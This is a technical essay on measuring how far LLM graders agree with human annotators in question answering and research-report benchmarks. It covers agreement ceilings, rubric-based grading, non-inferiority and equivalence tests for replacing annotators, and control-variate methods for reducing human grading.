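Krishna and colleagues found that a system could beat the human score on word overlap while giving worse answers. Their system's answers to ELI5 questions scored 24.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. The longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, averaged 21.2. But when they showed people both answers, 68% of the judgments favoured the human one, 14% favoured the system's, and the rest were ties.

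Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, almost as much as the human answers. Long texts on the same subject share many words whether or not they answer the question, and the researchers found that shortening their system's answers lowered its score. A ceiling of 21.2 on this measure is therefore almost no indication of how well people answer questions.

The human comparisons had weaknesses too, since most of the judges were computer science students who said they often didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether an answer was correct. They said both answers were often fluent but one eventually went off topic, which a non-expert can notice.

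Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair of answers and explained their choices. One expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top but not at the sides. The expert preferred the answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics.

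In a sample of 50 explanations from each group, experts mentioned accuracy 36 times and non-expert crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for experts twice as often as for crowdworkers, who cared more about whether an answer was short and specific. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

The experts still disagreed with each other. In the four fields with more than one expert, kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Across these fields, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. The best automatic grader, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences, matched the experts' choices only 69% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer matched them 68% of the time.

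Xu and colleagues argue that people can reasonably value different qualities, so disagreement doesn't mean an expert has judged badly. They recommend scoring qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately and dropping the single overall score.

### Five experts and 600 pairs of reports

Later benchmarks score separate qualities with language models, but researchers still often check the result against people's overall preferences. Hwang and colleagues tested this practice on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems search the scientific literature and write reports on computer science questions. Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them:

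- **Answer recall:** how much of the necessary content the report covers
- **Answer relevance:** how many of its paragraphs address the question
- **Citation precision:** how many of the cited sources support the claims they accompany
- **Citation recall:** how many of the claims have full support from their citations

Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, compared reports from six systems. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each set of medals gives three pairwise judgments, so two experts judged each of 600 pairs.

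The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs, and the grader matched the experts on 51.6%. Where the experts agreed, the grader matched them only 62.4% of the time. It therefore contradicted both experts on about 21% of all pairs, and comparing the two overall rates doesn't show these errors.

As with short answers, a grader can score above the human figure. One that matched one of the two experts whenever they disagreed could reach 77.5%. Hwang and colleagues tried other graders on the same reports, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning reached 57.1% and GPT-5.1 reached 55.2%, both slightly above the human figure. With 600 pairs, differences this small could be due to chance.

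### How ties change the figure

Allowing ties lowers agreement because experts choose among three verdicts instead of two. Two people guessing evenly at random would agree half the time with two options, but only a third of the time with three. An expert who calls two reports equal also counts as disagreeing with one who slightly prefers the first, even though their opinions may be very close.

The grader's numerical scores are rarely identical, so the researchers counted two scores as a tie if they differed by less than a threshold. They set the threshold so that the grader produced about as many ties as the experts did, but this doesn't ensure that the ties fall on the same pairs.

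Hwang and colleagues report that agreement between experts rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when only one expert calls it a tie. The two figures can't both be right for the same set of pairs. The experts disagreed on 45% of them, so even half credit for every disagreement would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

The reported figure is consistent with full credit. If full credit was given, only one of the experts called a tie on 27.9% of the pairs, and the experts preferred opposite reports on another 17.1%. Either way, much of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference worth noting, not about which report was better.

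### Why the choice of systems matters

Experts find it harder to choose between reports of similar quality. Hwang and colleagues showed this by recalculating agreement for different groups of systems:

| Systems compared | Two experts | Grader and experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
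| One strong, one average and one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong and one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same grader is 12 points below the human figure in one row and more than 10 points above it in another. When one system is clearly better, the grader can favour it more consistently than individual experts do, much as a system can exceed human agreement on noisy labels.

The extreme rows somewhat exaggerate the difference. If the researchers sampled the systems evenly, each comparison of two systems uses only about 40 pairs of reports. They also chose the strong and weak systems using the experts' rankings, and the grader happened to rank those two systems first and last.

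### Agreement about reports and agreement about systems

Graders usually agree with people more closely on systems' overall results than on individual items. In the six-system test, Kendall's tau between the grader and the experts was 0.40 for overall results and 0.25 for individual reports.

Averaging explains much of this, because random errors in individual judgments largely cancel out over many questions. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and an expert and a grader each prefer its report on 60% of questions, independently of each other. They will agree on only 52% of the questions. But over 100 questions, each has about a 97% chance of preferring the better system on more than half, so they will name the same overall winner about 95% of the time.

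Consistent errors do not cancel out. The grader ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Elicit was in three of the four pairs that the grader misordered, and excluding it raised the system-level tau to 0.70. The researchers had converted all the reports to one format and suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts, in which case the disagreement was not entirely due to the grader.

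A grader's scores can correlate strongly with experts' scores at the system level even if the grader often disagrees with experts on individual pairs of reports. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reports that use both text and images, compared a full grading method with a simple prompt. The simple prompt agreed with the majority of experts on 61.2% of pairs of reports and the full method on 73.5%. Their system-level correlations with the experts' scores were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.96.

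The same caution applies to *LifeSearch* (2026), in which people and an automatic grader ranked seven systems on 30 everyday and professional research tasks. Tau between the two rankings was 0.81, and both had the top four systems in the same order. This is good evidence that the grader can rank those systems, but it doesn't show how often the grader would pick the better of two reports on a single task.

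### Knowing the subject better

Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller studies to test whether experts with deeper knowledge agree more with a good grader. In both, experts compared reports overall and scored each of the four qualities. In the first, four experts chose existing questions in or near their fields. In the second, five experts wrote new questions on subjects they knew intimately, often from their own research.

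The grader agreed with the annotators' overall preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs of reports in the first study and 57.3% of 75 pairs in the second. The researchers conclude that the grader is closer to a general researcher than to a specialist. The evidence for this is weak, because a gap of eight points could easily arise by chance with so few pairs. The two studies also used different questions, and another system had replaced Elicit in the second.

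Agreement about relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7% when annotators had deeper expertise, but agreement about whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63.3% to 53.3%. The researchers suggest that specialists have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs.

In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 passages on which they and the grader had disagreed about relevance, and saw the grader's reasoning where it was available. They kept their original view only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, the less specialised experts more often switched to the grader's view, while the specialists more often called the difference a matter of opinion. Seeing the reasoning may have encouraged them to give way. Resnik and Lin warn that people tend to do this when they review a colleague's choice.

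Only one expert judged each question in the two studies, so neither provides a ceiling based on human agreement. The 55.0% from the main study can't serve as that ceiling, because those experts received questions at random.

### Graders above and below the human figure

Hwang and colleagues also collected results from other research-report benchmarks. Of those that reported both figures, some had graders below human agreement and one had a grader above it:

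| Benchmark | Systems compared | Human agreement | Agreement of grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | 0.87 (kappa) | 0.72 (kappa) |

The last row uses a different measure from the rest, and the other rows differ in their systems, questions, annotators and treatment of ties, so the table doesn't show that DeepResearch Bench has the best grader or that ResearchQA has the most reliable annotators. Changing only the systems moved ScholarQA-CS2's human agreement figure by 18 points and its grader's by 40.

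The questions in *ResearchQA* were also easier to agree about. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove questions whose good answers might vary a lot, so that experts would give similar ratings. Their human study compared two systems rather than three, and they report the grader's agreement as 74%, one percentage point lower than in the table.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 70 annotators to score reports on 50 Chinese tasks. Three annotators scored each task's reports, and no annotator handled more than three tasks. ScholarQA-CS2 had only five experts, so one unusual expert could affect its figures much more.

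As with short answers, a grader can score above the human agreement figure when it is compared with a majority verdict. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* reports 69.8% human agreement, while its full grading method reached 73.5% agreement with the majority of three experts. If 69.8% is how often two experts agree, and their errors are independent, each expert is right about 81% of the time and the majority about 91%. A fourth expert would then agree with the majority about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the grader did.

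### Splitting an answer into separate questions

A rubric replaces one difficult judgment with a list of smaller ones. The criteria for a medical answer might include telling the user to call an ambulance and asking for missing information. The grader usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is the share of criteria it meets, sometimes with more weight on the important ones.

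Narrow questions can produce high agreement. In *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks for businesses, four people checked whether each of 264 insights from AI reports appeared in a list of correct ones. They agreed with the automatic grader on 91.3%, but kappa was 0.683, which implies that about 84% of the verdicts were the same, either "present" or "absent".

Medical criteria are harder to agree on. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores responses to health questions with rubrics written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether responses met particular criteria. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so this rate of disagreement would give a kappa just under 0.4.

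According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the original HealthBench study reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model grader. These figures closely match the macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader. The reported figures are probably not simple percentages of matching verdicts, since physicians gave the same verdict on 77.5% of cases.

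GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas correctly say that the physicians' disagreement "mechanically" limits the grader's score, but a grader could still match about 89% of the individual verdicts by agreeing with one physician whenever the physicians disagreed.

### What rubrics leave to disagree about

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians still disagree. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient graders were not the main reason. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to inconsistent judgment of particular cases, but that share must also include real differences in whether the responses met the criteria.

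Which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not help much. This doesn't rule out a benefit from making all the criteria clearer, because the study compared only 34, and most of HealthBench's criteria require judging quality rather than checking facts.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

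Rubrics also move some disagreement to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the criteria and their weights. In the earlier example, report A has 80% coverage and 70% of its claims supported, while report B has 60% and 100%. If both qualities count equally, B wins by 80 to 75. If coverage counts twice as much, A wins by about 77 to 73. Graders who use the first rubric will all prefer B, but their agreement doesn't show that B is the better report.

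Experts weigh the qualities of an answer differently. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall preferences with the same expert's scores for separate qualities. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims. The benchmark gives its four scores equal weight, which may not match any of the experts' priorities. Du and colleagues have a language model choose the criteria and weights for each task, though experts might disagree about both.

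People also disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric. Yifei and colleagues asked experts to check the items in three kinds of automatically generated rubric. In 69% to 74% of cases, the experts thought that leaving out an item would make an answer worse. A grader could therefore apply every item correctly and still mark an answer down for omitting something an expert wouldn't miss.

Having an expert write a rubric doesn't guarantee that experts will prefer it. When Hwang and colleagues had experts compare rubrics for the same questions, rubrics that a language model had compiled from several sets of suggestions won 70% of their comparisons, while human-written rubrics won 28%. The experts judged how complete and usable the rubrics looked, not whether they led to better grades.

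The same study shows that experts and the grader can disagree because they check different claims. At first, the experts picked five to eight important claims in each report and checked their citations, while the grader chose its own claims. Agreement on the two citation scores was between 50% and 63%. The researchers then gave 15 scientists the same claims that the grader had checked. Agreement rose to 69% on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a source supported it. The people and the scoring had also changed, so using the same claims can't explain the whole gain. When the scientists and the grader disagreed about full support, the grader was more lenient 85% of the time.

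Rubrics are therefore most useful when the benchmark's builders can justify the criteria independently of the graders' agreement. To test whether a grader applies a rubric correctly, people have to answer the same narrow questions themselves. They also have to judge whole answers without the rubric to test whether it measures quality. In the study with questions near the experts' fields, the grader's coverage scores matched the experts' coverage ratings for 58.3% of pairs but matched their overall preferences for only 25.0%.

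### Using graders' explanations

Some disagreement comes from people using the same scale differently, and their written explanations can reveal this. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), five crowdworkers graded how completely each answer covered the relevant information in a news article. They marked it as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, and explained why. ChatGPT then converted each grade and explanation into a score from 0 to 100.

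In one case, two workers agreed about the facts but chose different labels. Both noticed that none of the information in an answer about the Sacramento Kings basketball team was in the article. One marked the answer as missing all information, while the other marked it complete because it seemed a plausible explanation. ChatGPT gave both judgments a score of 0.

Across all the answers, the average correlation between two workers rose only from 0.33 to 0.35, and it fell for 12 of the 28 pairs of workers. When the researchers excluded answers that both workers had marked complete, the correlation rose more, from −0.03 to 0.15, and it improved for 26 of the 28 pairs. The starting figure was bound to be low because excluding those answers removes the cases on which the workers most clearly agreed.

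Higher agreement after rescaling could also come from ChatGPT grading the answers itself. The correlation rose further, to 0.38, when the researchers gave ChatGPT the question and the answer, but they rejected this version because they suspected ChatGPT was grading the answer instead of interpreting the worker's explanation. They had no independently correct scores to check against, so they could show that the workers' scores agreed more closely after rescaling but not that they were more accurate.

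## Statistical tests of whether a grader is as good as a human annotator

Kappa is an estimate that depends on which answers are graded and who grades them. If two people's grades have a kappa of 0.80 and a language model's kappa with each of them is 0.78, these figures therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the model is about as good as a person. Researchers have recently proposed three yes-or-no tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator, which account for some of this uncertainty.

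### Why finding no difference is not enough

If two people agree on 90 of 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%. The interval for kappa is wider. If the two grades are equally common, kappa is 0.80 and its interval is 0.65 to 0.89. If each person marks 90% of the answers correct, as in the earlier example, kappa is 0.44 and its interval is about 0.16 to 0.73, which runs from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

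Suppose a model grades the same answers and matches the first person on 84 of them. On 12 answers the second person matches the first and the model doesn't, and on six the model matches and the second person doesn't. The difference between the model and the second person is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but the confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 14 points, so the model could be slightly better than the second person or a good deal worse. If a model passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, a researcher can make passing easier by collecting fewer grades.

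A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the model is worse than a person by more than a chosen margin. The model passes only if the data rule this out. With a margin of ten points, the model in the example fails, because the true gap could plausibly be 13 points. If the gap stayed at six points, the model would need about 300 answers to pass. An equivalence test is stricter, because the data must also rule out that the model is better by more than the margin.

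Grading more answers doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of annotators. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted simulations to seven datasets to find how many human ratings researchers need to show reliably that one model is better than another. Even five to ten ratings per item were often too few. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results. The datasets include ratings of how offensive or toxic a text is, and people probably disagree less when they grade factual answers. Still, studies of automatic graders rarely have many annotators. *Judge's Verdict*, for example, had three.

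### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a non-inferiority test that compares the model with each person separately. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For grading answers, it works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same grade as the model, and the share who gave the same grade as the person left out.
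3. Count the answers on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beat. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

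The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model gets the most leeway when compared with experts because they are expensive and hard to find.

The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose the model is closer than the left-out person to the remaining annotators on eight of 100 answers, the person is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 88% and the person's is 92%. The model beats this person with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.0003) or 0.15 (p = 0.008), but not with 0.1 (p = 0.09). In real data, Calderon and colleagues found that the four models they examined passed almost everywhere with margins above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with margins below 0.05.

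The correction in step 5, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, keeps the expected share of wins that are false below 5%. With three annotators, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. It finds the largest p-value within its own limit, then counts a win for that one and every smaller one. P-values of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.20 give the grader two wins, so it passes. P-values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20 give it no wins, although two of them are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

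Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of which involved grading short factual answers. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. A model's accuracy against the majority vote is hard to interpret by itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed a task with 16 possible labels although it matched the majority only 39% of the time, because pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time when comparing pairs of conversations, but it beat none of the three experts. Most of those pairs had only two human verdicts, so "the remaining annotators" were usually just one person.

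### A grader that marks everything correct

The test can pass a program that detects no wrong answers when one grade is much more common than the other, as is often the case in question answering. If three experts agree on all 100 answers, marking 90 correct and ten incorrect, a program that marks everything correct ties with each expert on 90 answers and loses on ten. The gap of 0.10 is within the margin of 0.2, so the program passes (p = 0.0006).

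Calderon and colleagues point out this flaw themselves. In one of their datasets, the majority gave the top score to 89% of the summaries, and a model that always gave the top score would pass. They correct for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its majority grade's frequency. In the example, the ten incorrect answers then together count as much as the 90 correct ones, the gap rises to 0.50, and the program fails.

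### Comparing written answers

The same test can compare a question-answering system with the people who write answers. Researchers only have to replace the share of matching grades with the average similarity between one answer and the others.

Token F1 could serve as the similarity measure. Suppose three people answer the Napoleon question with "1804", "mai 1804" and "en mai 1804", and a system answers "mai 1804". When the test leaves out "1804", the system's average similarity to the other two answers is 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the person who wrote "1804". When it leaves out "en mai 1804", the system scores 0.83 and the person scores 0.65. When it leaves out "mai 1804", they tie. The system scores at least as high as every person by choosing the middle wording, although all four answers mean the same thing. The test also differs from ordinary benchmark scoring because it averages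 the similarities instead of keeping only the best match.

Calderon and colleagues tested this version on people's short descriptions of abstract shapes, such as "flamingo", "ice skater" and "yoga pose" for the same picture. They measured similarity with a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. Only one of the four models they tried, Gemini 1.5 Flash, passed with a simple prompt.

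### The best possible grader under this test

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best grader would always return the annotators' majority vote if closeness means the share of identical grades. If the grades are numbers and closeness depends on squared error, the best grader would return the annotators' average grade.

The best grader under this test gives each answer the majority grade, and it does at least as well as every person on every answer. Suppose three of five people mark an answer correct and two mark it incorrect, so the grader marks it correct. If the test leaves out one of the three, that person and the grader tie because they gave the same grade. If it leaves out one of the two, three of the remaining four people agree with the grader and only one agrees with the person left out, so the grader scores higher. The same reasoning works for any number of people and grades,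 because leaving out someone in the minority removes a vote from that person's own side.

A model isn't given the annotators' votes, but it can still beat individual annotators if it predicts the majority well. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. When one person is left out, a model that is always right would agree with the other two more than that person does on 12.8% of answers, less on 0.8%, and equally on the rest. With 100 answers, it would typically beat each person even if the test gave it no margin.

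Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by how often they do at least as well as the person left out, averaged over all the annotators. This figure includes ties, so a model can score high and still do worse than the person. In the earlier example, the model's figure was 88% and the person's was 92%.

They adapt the test to questions with known answers by comparing the model and the human annotators with the answer key and setting the margin to zero. In their example, three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and a model scores 70. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its winning rate is 0.33. The winning rate would be a useful addition to leaderboards that report a single human score.

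### Swapping one grade in a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to grade many of the same answers. In large projects each person often grades only a few, and some datasets don't record who gave which grade. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, who include all three developers of the earlier test, designed a version that needs only several human grades for each item:

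1. Draw a random sample of answers, with repeats allowed, as large as the original set.
2. For each answer, draw three of its human grades at random.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's grade.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

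The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here *k* is the number of grades in each panel and *c* is a constant, normally 0.1. With a human alpha of 0.60 and panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so alpha in the mixed panel may fall to 0.56. With a human alpha of 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

The mixed panel still contains two people, so the loss in the panel understates how far the model itself may fall short. Of the three pairs in the panel, one consists of two people and two include the model. If the model uses each grade as often as people do, the panel's alpha is the average over the three pairs. For the panel to reach 0.56 when people have an alpha of 0.60 with each other, the model's alpha with people must be 0.54:

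(0.60 + 0.54 + 0.54) / 3 = 0.56

In a panel of ten, only a fifth of the pairs include the model, so swapping one grade changes alpha much less. The factor 3/*k* reduces the margin to 0.012, which again corresponds to an alpha of 0.54 between the model and people. By the same calculation, with the human kappa of 0.801 in *Judge's Verdict*, a model's kappa could fall to roughly 0.77, before allowing for sampling error. That is stricter than the study's own rule, under which a model with a kappa of 0.753 passed.

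### How well the panel test works

Omar and colleagues chose the constant of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels and controlled whether the model was more accurate than the people. With 200 items and four possible labels, models that were better than people passed 98% of the time, and worse models passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, better models passed 88% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly accepted models, the new test accepted more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

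A grader that marks answers as correct or incorrect is harder to test, because chance agreement is more likely with only two labels. In the simulations with two labels, better models passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items. A researcher checking such a grader should therefore plan for more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues generally recommend.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed (35%). With the best of up to five kinds of prompt, 95 passed (47%). Some of the extra 24 passes may be due to luck, since a model that gets several attempts is more likely to pass by chance.

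In 49 of the 71 passes, the swap raised the panel's average alpha. Some of these models may still have needed the margin to pass, because the test depends on the low end of the resampled results, not their average. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating how lonely a writer seemed, where the human alpha was 0.90.

One of the 20 datasets, in which people label what small pictures show, also has known correct labels. The human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is the best evidence that the test selects accurate models in practice, but none of the datasets involved grading answers to factual questions.

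The two tests often disagree about real models. They gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases on the datasets where Omar and colleagues could run both. Each test passed the model in just under half the cases (44 and 42), so they would often agree by chance, and the kappa between them is only 0.44. On a dataset about irony, the new test passed nine models and the old one passed none. Without correct labels to check against, we can't tell which test is right in these cases, but a single pass is clearly weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

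### Asking for equivalence

The third test checks whether a model's labels can pass for a human annotator's. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) call it a Statistical Turing Test. They replace each person in a group of annotators with the model, one at a time, and average the resulting alphas. The model passes if this average is within a margin of the human group's alpha. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items.

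| | Alternative Annotator Test | AltRA-Test | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The model and each person, by closeness to the other people | Panels with and without one grade from the model | A human group, with and without one person replaced |
| Human grades needed | At least three people who share many items | At least three grades per item, from anyone | Two groups who label the same items |
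| Margin | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the annotators | A tenth of human disagreement, for panels of three | A fraction of the gap between two human groups |
| A model that clearly raises agreement | Can pass | Can pass | Fails |
| Recommended number of items | 50 to 100 | At least 100 | At least 80 |

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judging whether political statements were true. On the films, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed the equivalence test (p = 0.004). On the political statements, the model failed the test (p = 0.155) even though alpha was nearly the same for people alone (0.098) as with the model included (0.100), so similar alphas were not enough to show equivalence.

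The second result is weak evidence about the model, because the people hardly agreed with each other. Replacing a person with random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, a drop well within the average margin of 0.034, although random labels also failed the test. Omar and colleagues advise against testing for replacement when human alpha is below 0.2, which would rule out the political statements and, just barely, the films. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random usually passed the AltRA-Test when human alpha was below 0.05 and never passed when human alpha was above 0.1.

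The Statistical Turing Test also resamples the same items hundreds of times and treats the number of resamples as its sample size, so adding resamples makes the result look more certain without adding any data. The AltRA-Test avoids this by measuring how widely the resampled results are spread.

The second problem is that the recommended minimum of 80 items comes from a formula in which He and colleagues set *z* to 0.95, which appears to be the confidence level rather than the corresponding *z* value. Using 1.64, the usual one-sided value for 95% confidence, would raise the minimum to nearly 240.

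Non-inferiority is the better test for most benchmarks, because a grader doesn't need to be as inconsistent as a person. Equivalence testing makes sense when researchers want to preserve the variety of human opinion, but it requires more data. In an equivalence version of the AltRA-Test, a model exactly as accurate as people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

### What a pass leaves open

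All three tests measure agreement with human graders, so they can't detect mistakes that the model shares with them. If two of three graders make the same mistake and the model repeats it, the model will score higher on that answer than the third grader, who was right.

The same arithmetic disadvantages minority views. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators who disagreed about the correct labels. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if the model made fewer random errors than people did.

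They found a real example in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when all the ratings were pooled. When the researchers tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests may fail one by chance, but the pooled result did not reveal any problem.

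A model can pass the test by outperforming careless annotators, even if it isn't a good grader, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the test result and describe who the annotators were. When only one expert is available, they suggest testing whether the model or a group of non-experts agrees more closely with that expert.

### What noisy human grades cost

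Researchers can also combine human and automatic graders. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty and colleagues (2018) had people grade a sample of outputs and used an automatic metric to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. If the metric's average is higher on the sample than on all the outputs, the sample is probably better than the full set, so the researchers lower the human average to compensate. This method, known as control variates, doesn't introduce bias even if the metric is poor.

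The best metrics of the time reduced the cost of human grading for summaries and question answering by only 7% to 13%. *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) describes these reductions as marginal.

Weak metrics were one reason and noisy human grades were the other. If each answer gets one human grade, and the metric can score any number of answers for free, the share of human grades saved is:

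saving = ρ² × reliability

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and an answer's true score (the average grade that many people would give it), and the reliability is the reliability of a single human grade. Since ρ is at most 1, the share of human work a metric can save is at most the reliability. If half the answers are correct and people grade 80% of all answers correctly, the reliability is 0.36, so a perfect automatic grader would save 36% of the human work. If people grade 95% correctly, it would save 81%.

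Asking annotators better questions can therefore save as much as improving the metric. When Chaganty and colleagues had people correct summaries instead of rating them on a scale, the ratio of noise to real differences between summaries fell to a third. That would raise a reliability of 0.50 to 0.75 and increase the saving from any metric by half.

Choi and colleagues found that their correction for a grader's two error rates, which people have to measure first, rarely reduced the amount of human grading needed for newer models. They tested 56 pairs of models, with one model grading the other's answers. The correction needed fewer human grades than simple human checking for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its grades would have required four times as many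 human grades as simple checking. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of those questions correctly, so a grader that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

The choice of method seems to explain part of this. The table applies both methods to the error rates of Qwen3-32B on AMA-Bench, where it accepted 92.7% of right answers and 7.4% of wrong ones. It assumes that the human grades are always correct and that the model's grades cost nothing:

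| Change in human grades needed | System right 50% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for measured error rates | 63% fewer | 4% more |
| Control variates | 73% fewer | 49% fewer |

Correcting a model grader's scores with its measured error rates is not worthwhile when the system being tested is nearly always right, because human grades alone already give a precise estimate and the correction adds its own uncertainty. Control variates do better because they estimate the system's accuracy directly from the human grades and use the model's grades only to refine that estimate.

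Noise in the human grades would remove much of this benefit. If people graded only 80% of answers correctly and made mistakes independently of the model, the savings from control variates would fall from 73% to 26% for the weaker system and from 49% to 8% for the stronger one.
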